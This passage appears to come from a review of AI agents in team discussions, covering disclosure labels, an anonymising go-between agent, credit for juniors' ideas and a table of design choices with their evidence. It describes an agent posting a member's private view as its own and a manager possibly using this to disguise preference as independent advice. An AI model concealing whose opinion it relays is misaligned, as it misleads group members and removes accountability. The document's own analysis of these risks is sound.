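In Lee's groups, seniors used the agent's AI label as a reason to ignore it, which suggests that the label changes how people respond. Several participants thought they would have paid more attention to the same messages from a person. Labelling could therefore make a contrarian agent less hurtful and an advocate less persuasive. That is a reason to find better ways of supporting juniors rather than to disguise the software.

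Seniors knew that the go-between's messages came from an AI, but not that some of the opinions in them were their colleague's. Hiding the source can protect someone whose boss punishes disagreement, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it may still be useful in organisations where that happens. But it also leaves nobody clearly accountable for the argument, and one junior wondered who would be responsible if the agent's message changed the decision. A manager with access to the same feature could use it to make a personal preference look like independent advice.

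Even when the team adopts an idea that the agent passes on, the person who had the idea gets no credit. Suppose a junior engineer privately warns that a bracket will fail, the agent posts the warning without naming her, and the team redesigns the part. The product is safer, but her colleagues have no reason to expect more of her next time. Epistemic equity is only partly achieved, because the team uses her idea but still undervalues her.

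### Design choices and how well they have been tested

Designers have to decide how an agent will behave before all these questions are answered. Direct evidence supports some of their choices, while others are only sensible inferences.

| Design choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Avoid an agent that constantly contradicts people | Tested against a supportive agent and human groups, with concealed agents |
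| Let the agent raise its own objections to the majority's view | Tested in 12 groups, without a measure of decision quality |
| Do not pass off a member's private view as the agent's | Tested with 12 juniors |
| Do not rely on a matching voice to support a lone member | Tested with scripted recordings, with no overall benefit |
| Have the agent speak less | Not tested separately from other features |
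| Tell people which member is an AI | Not varied in these experiments |
| Make the group answer an objection before it decides | Proposed by Lee and colleagues, not tested |

Having the agent speak less is a reasonable default, because a talkative agent may lead people to contribute less. People wrote somewhat more with the quietest of Parisi's facilitators, but the models also differed in what they said. To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment would have to change only how often the same agent posts. Designers can also have the agent respond to the state of the discussion instead of posting at fixed intervals. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent should step in when a group converges quickly or repeats its agreement without new evidence.

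People are entitled to know who or what they are talking to, so disclosure is justified even if it does not improve discussions. Experiments can help designers decide how to disclose. A label beside every message reminds people constantly and may encourage them to skip what the agent writes. An introduction at the start that explains what the agent can see and when it will speak might inform them just as well.

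If a team uses a go-between, Lee and colleagues recommend letting the sender preview the message, edit it and choose when it appears. This would address the delay and any wording that feels foreign to the sender. The sender could also be allowed to claim the idea later, once the group has taken it seriously, though the team would have to know from the start that the agent sometimes speaks for its members.

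None of this helps if senior members ignore what they read. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each member write a short reply to an objection, or rate their confidence again, before the group votes. A team could apply the same rule to objections from people. A junior engineer who raises a concern under her own name would then get an answer from every colleague, and credit if she turned out to be right.
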